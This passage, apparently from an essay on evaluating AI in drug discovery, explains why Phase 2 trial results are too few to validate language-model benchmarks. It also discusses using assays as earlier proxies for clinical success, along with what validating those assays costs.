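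Waiting would not be enough, because researchers can learn very little about a model from one drug. Suppose 28% of the drugs chosen with one model would succeed in Phase 2, compared with 42.4% of those chosen with a better model, the improvement in the first table. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need Phase 2 results for about 170 drugs from each model, or 340 in total. The earlier analysis found only about 60 AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials altogether. Measuring the correlation between benchmark scores and clinical success would require results from many more than two models.

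Assays and animal models stay in use much longer than language models, so researchers can separately study how well their results predict clinical results. They can run an assay on old drugs whose clinical results are known and measure how well it predicts them. They can then test, within months, whether a current language model leads a team to choose compounds that do better in the assays that predicted well. Shaywitz warns that validating an early measurement takes a lot of time and money, and that a company has limited reason to pay for it because competitors benefit too. An assay might also predict clinical results less well for compounds that a language model has designed to score well in it.
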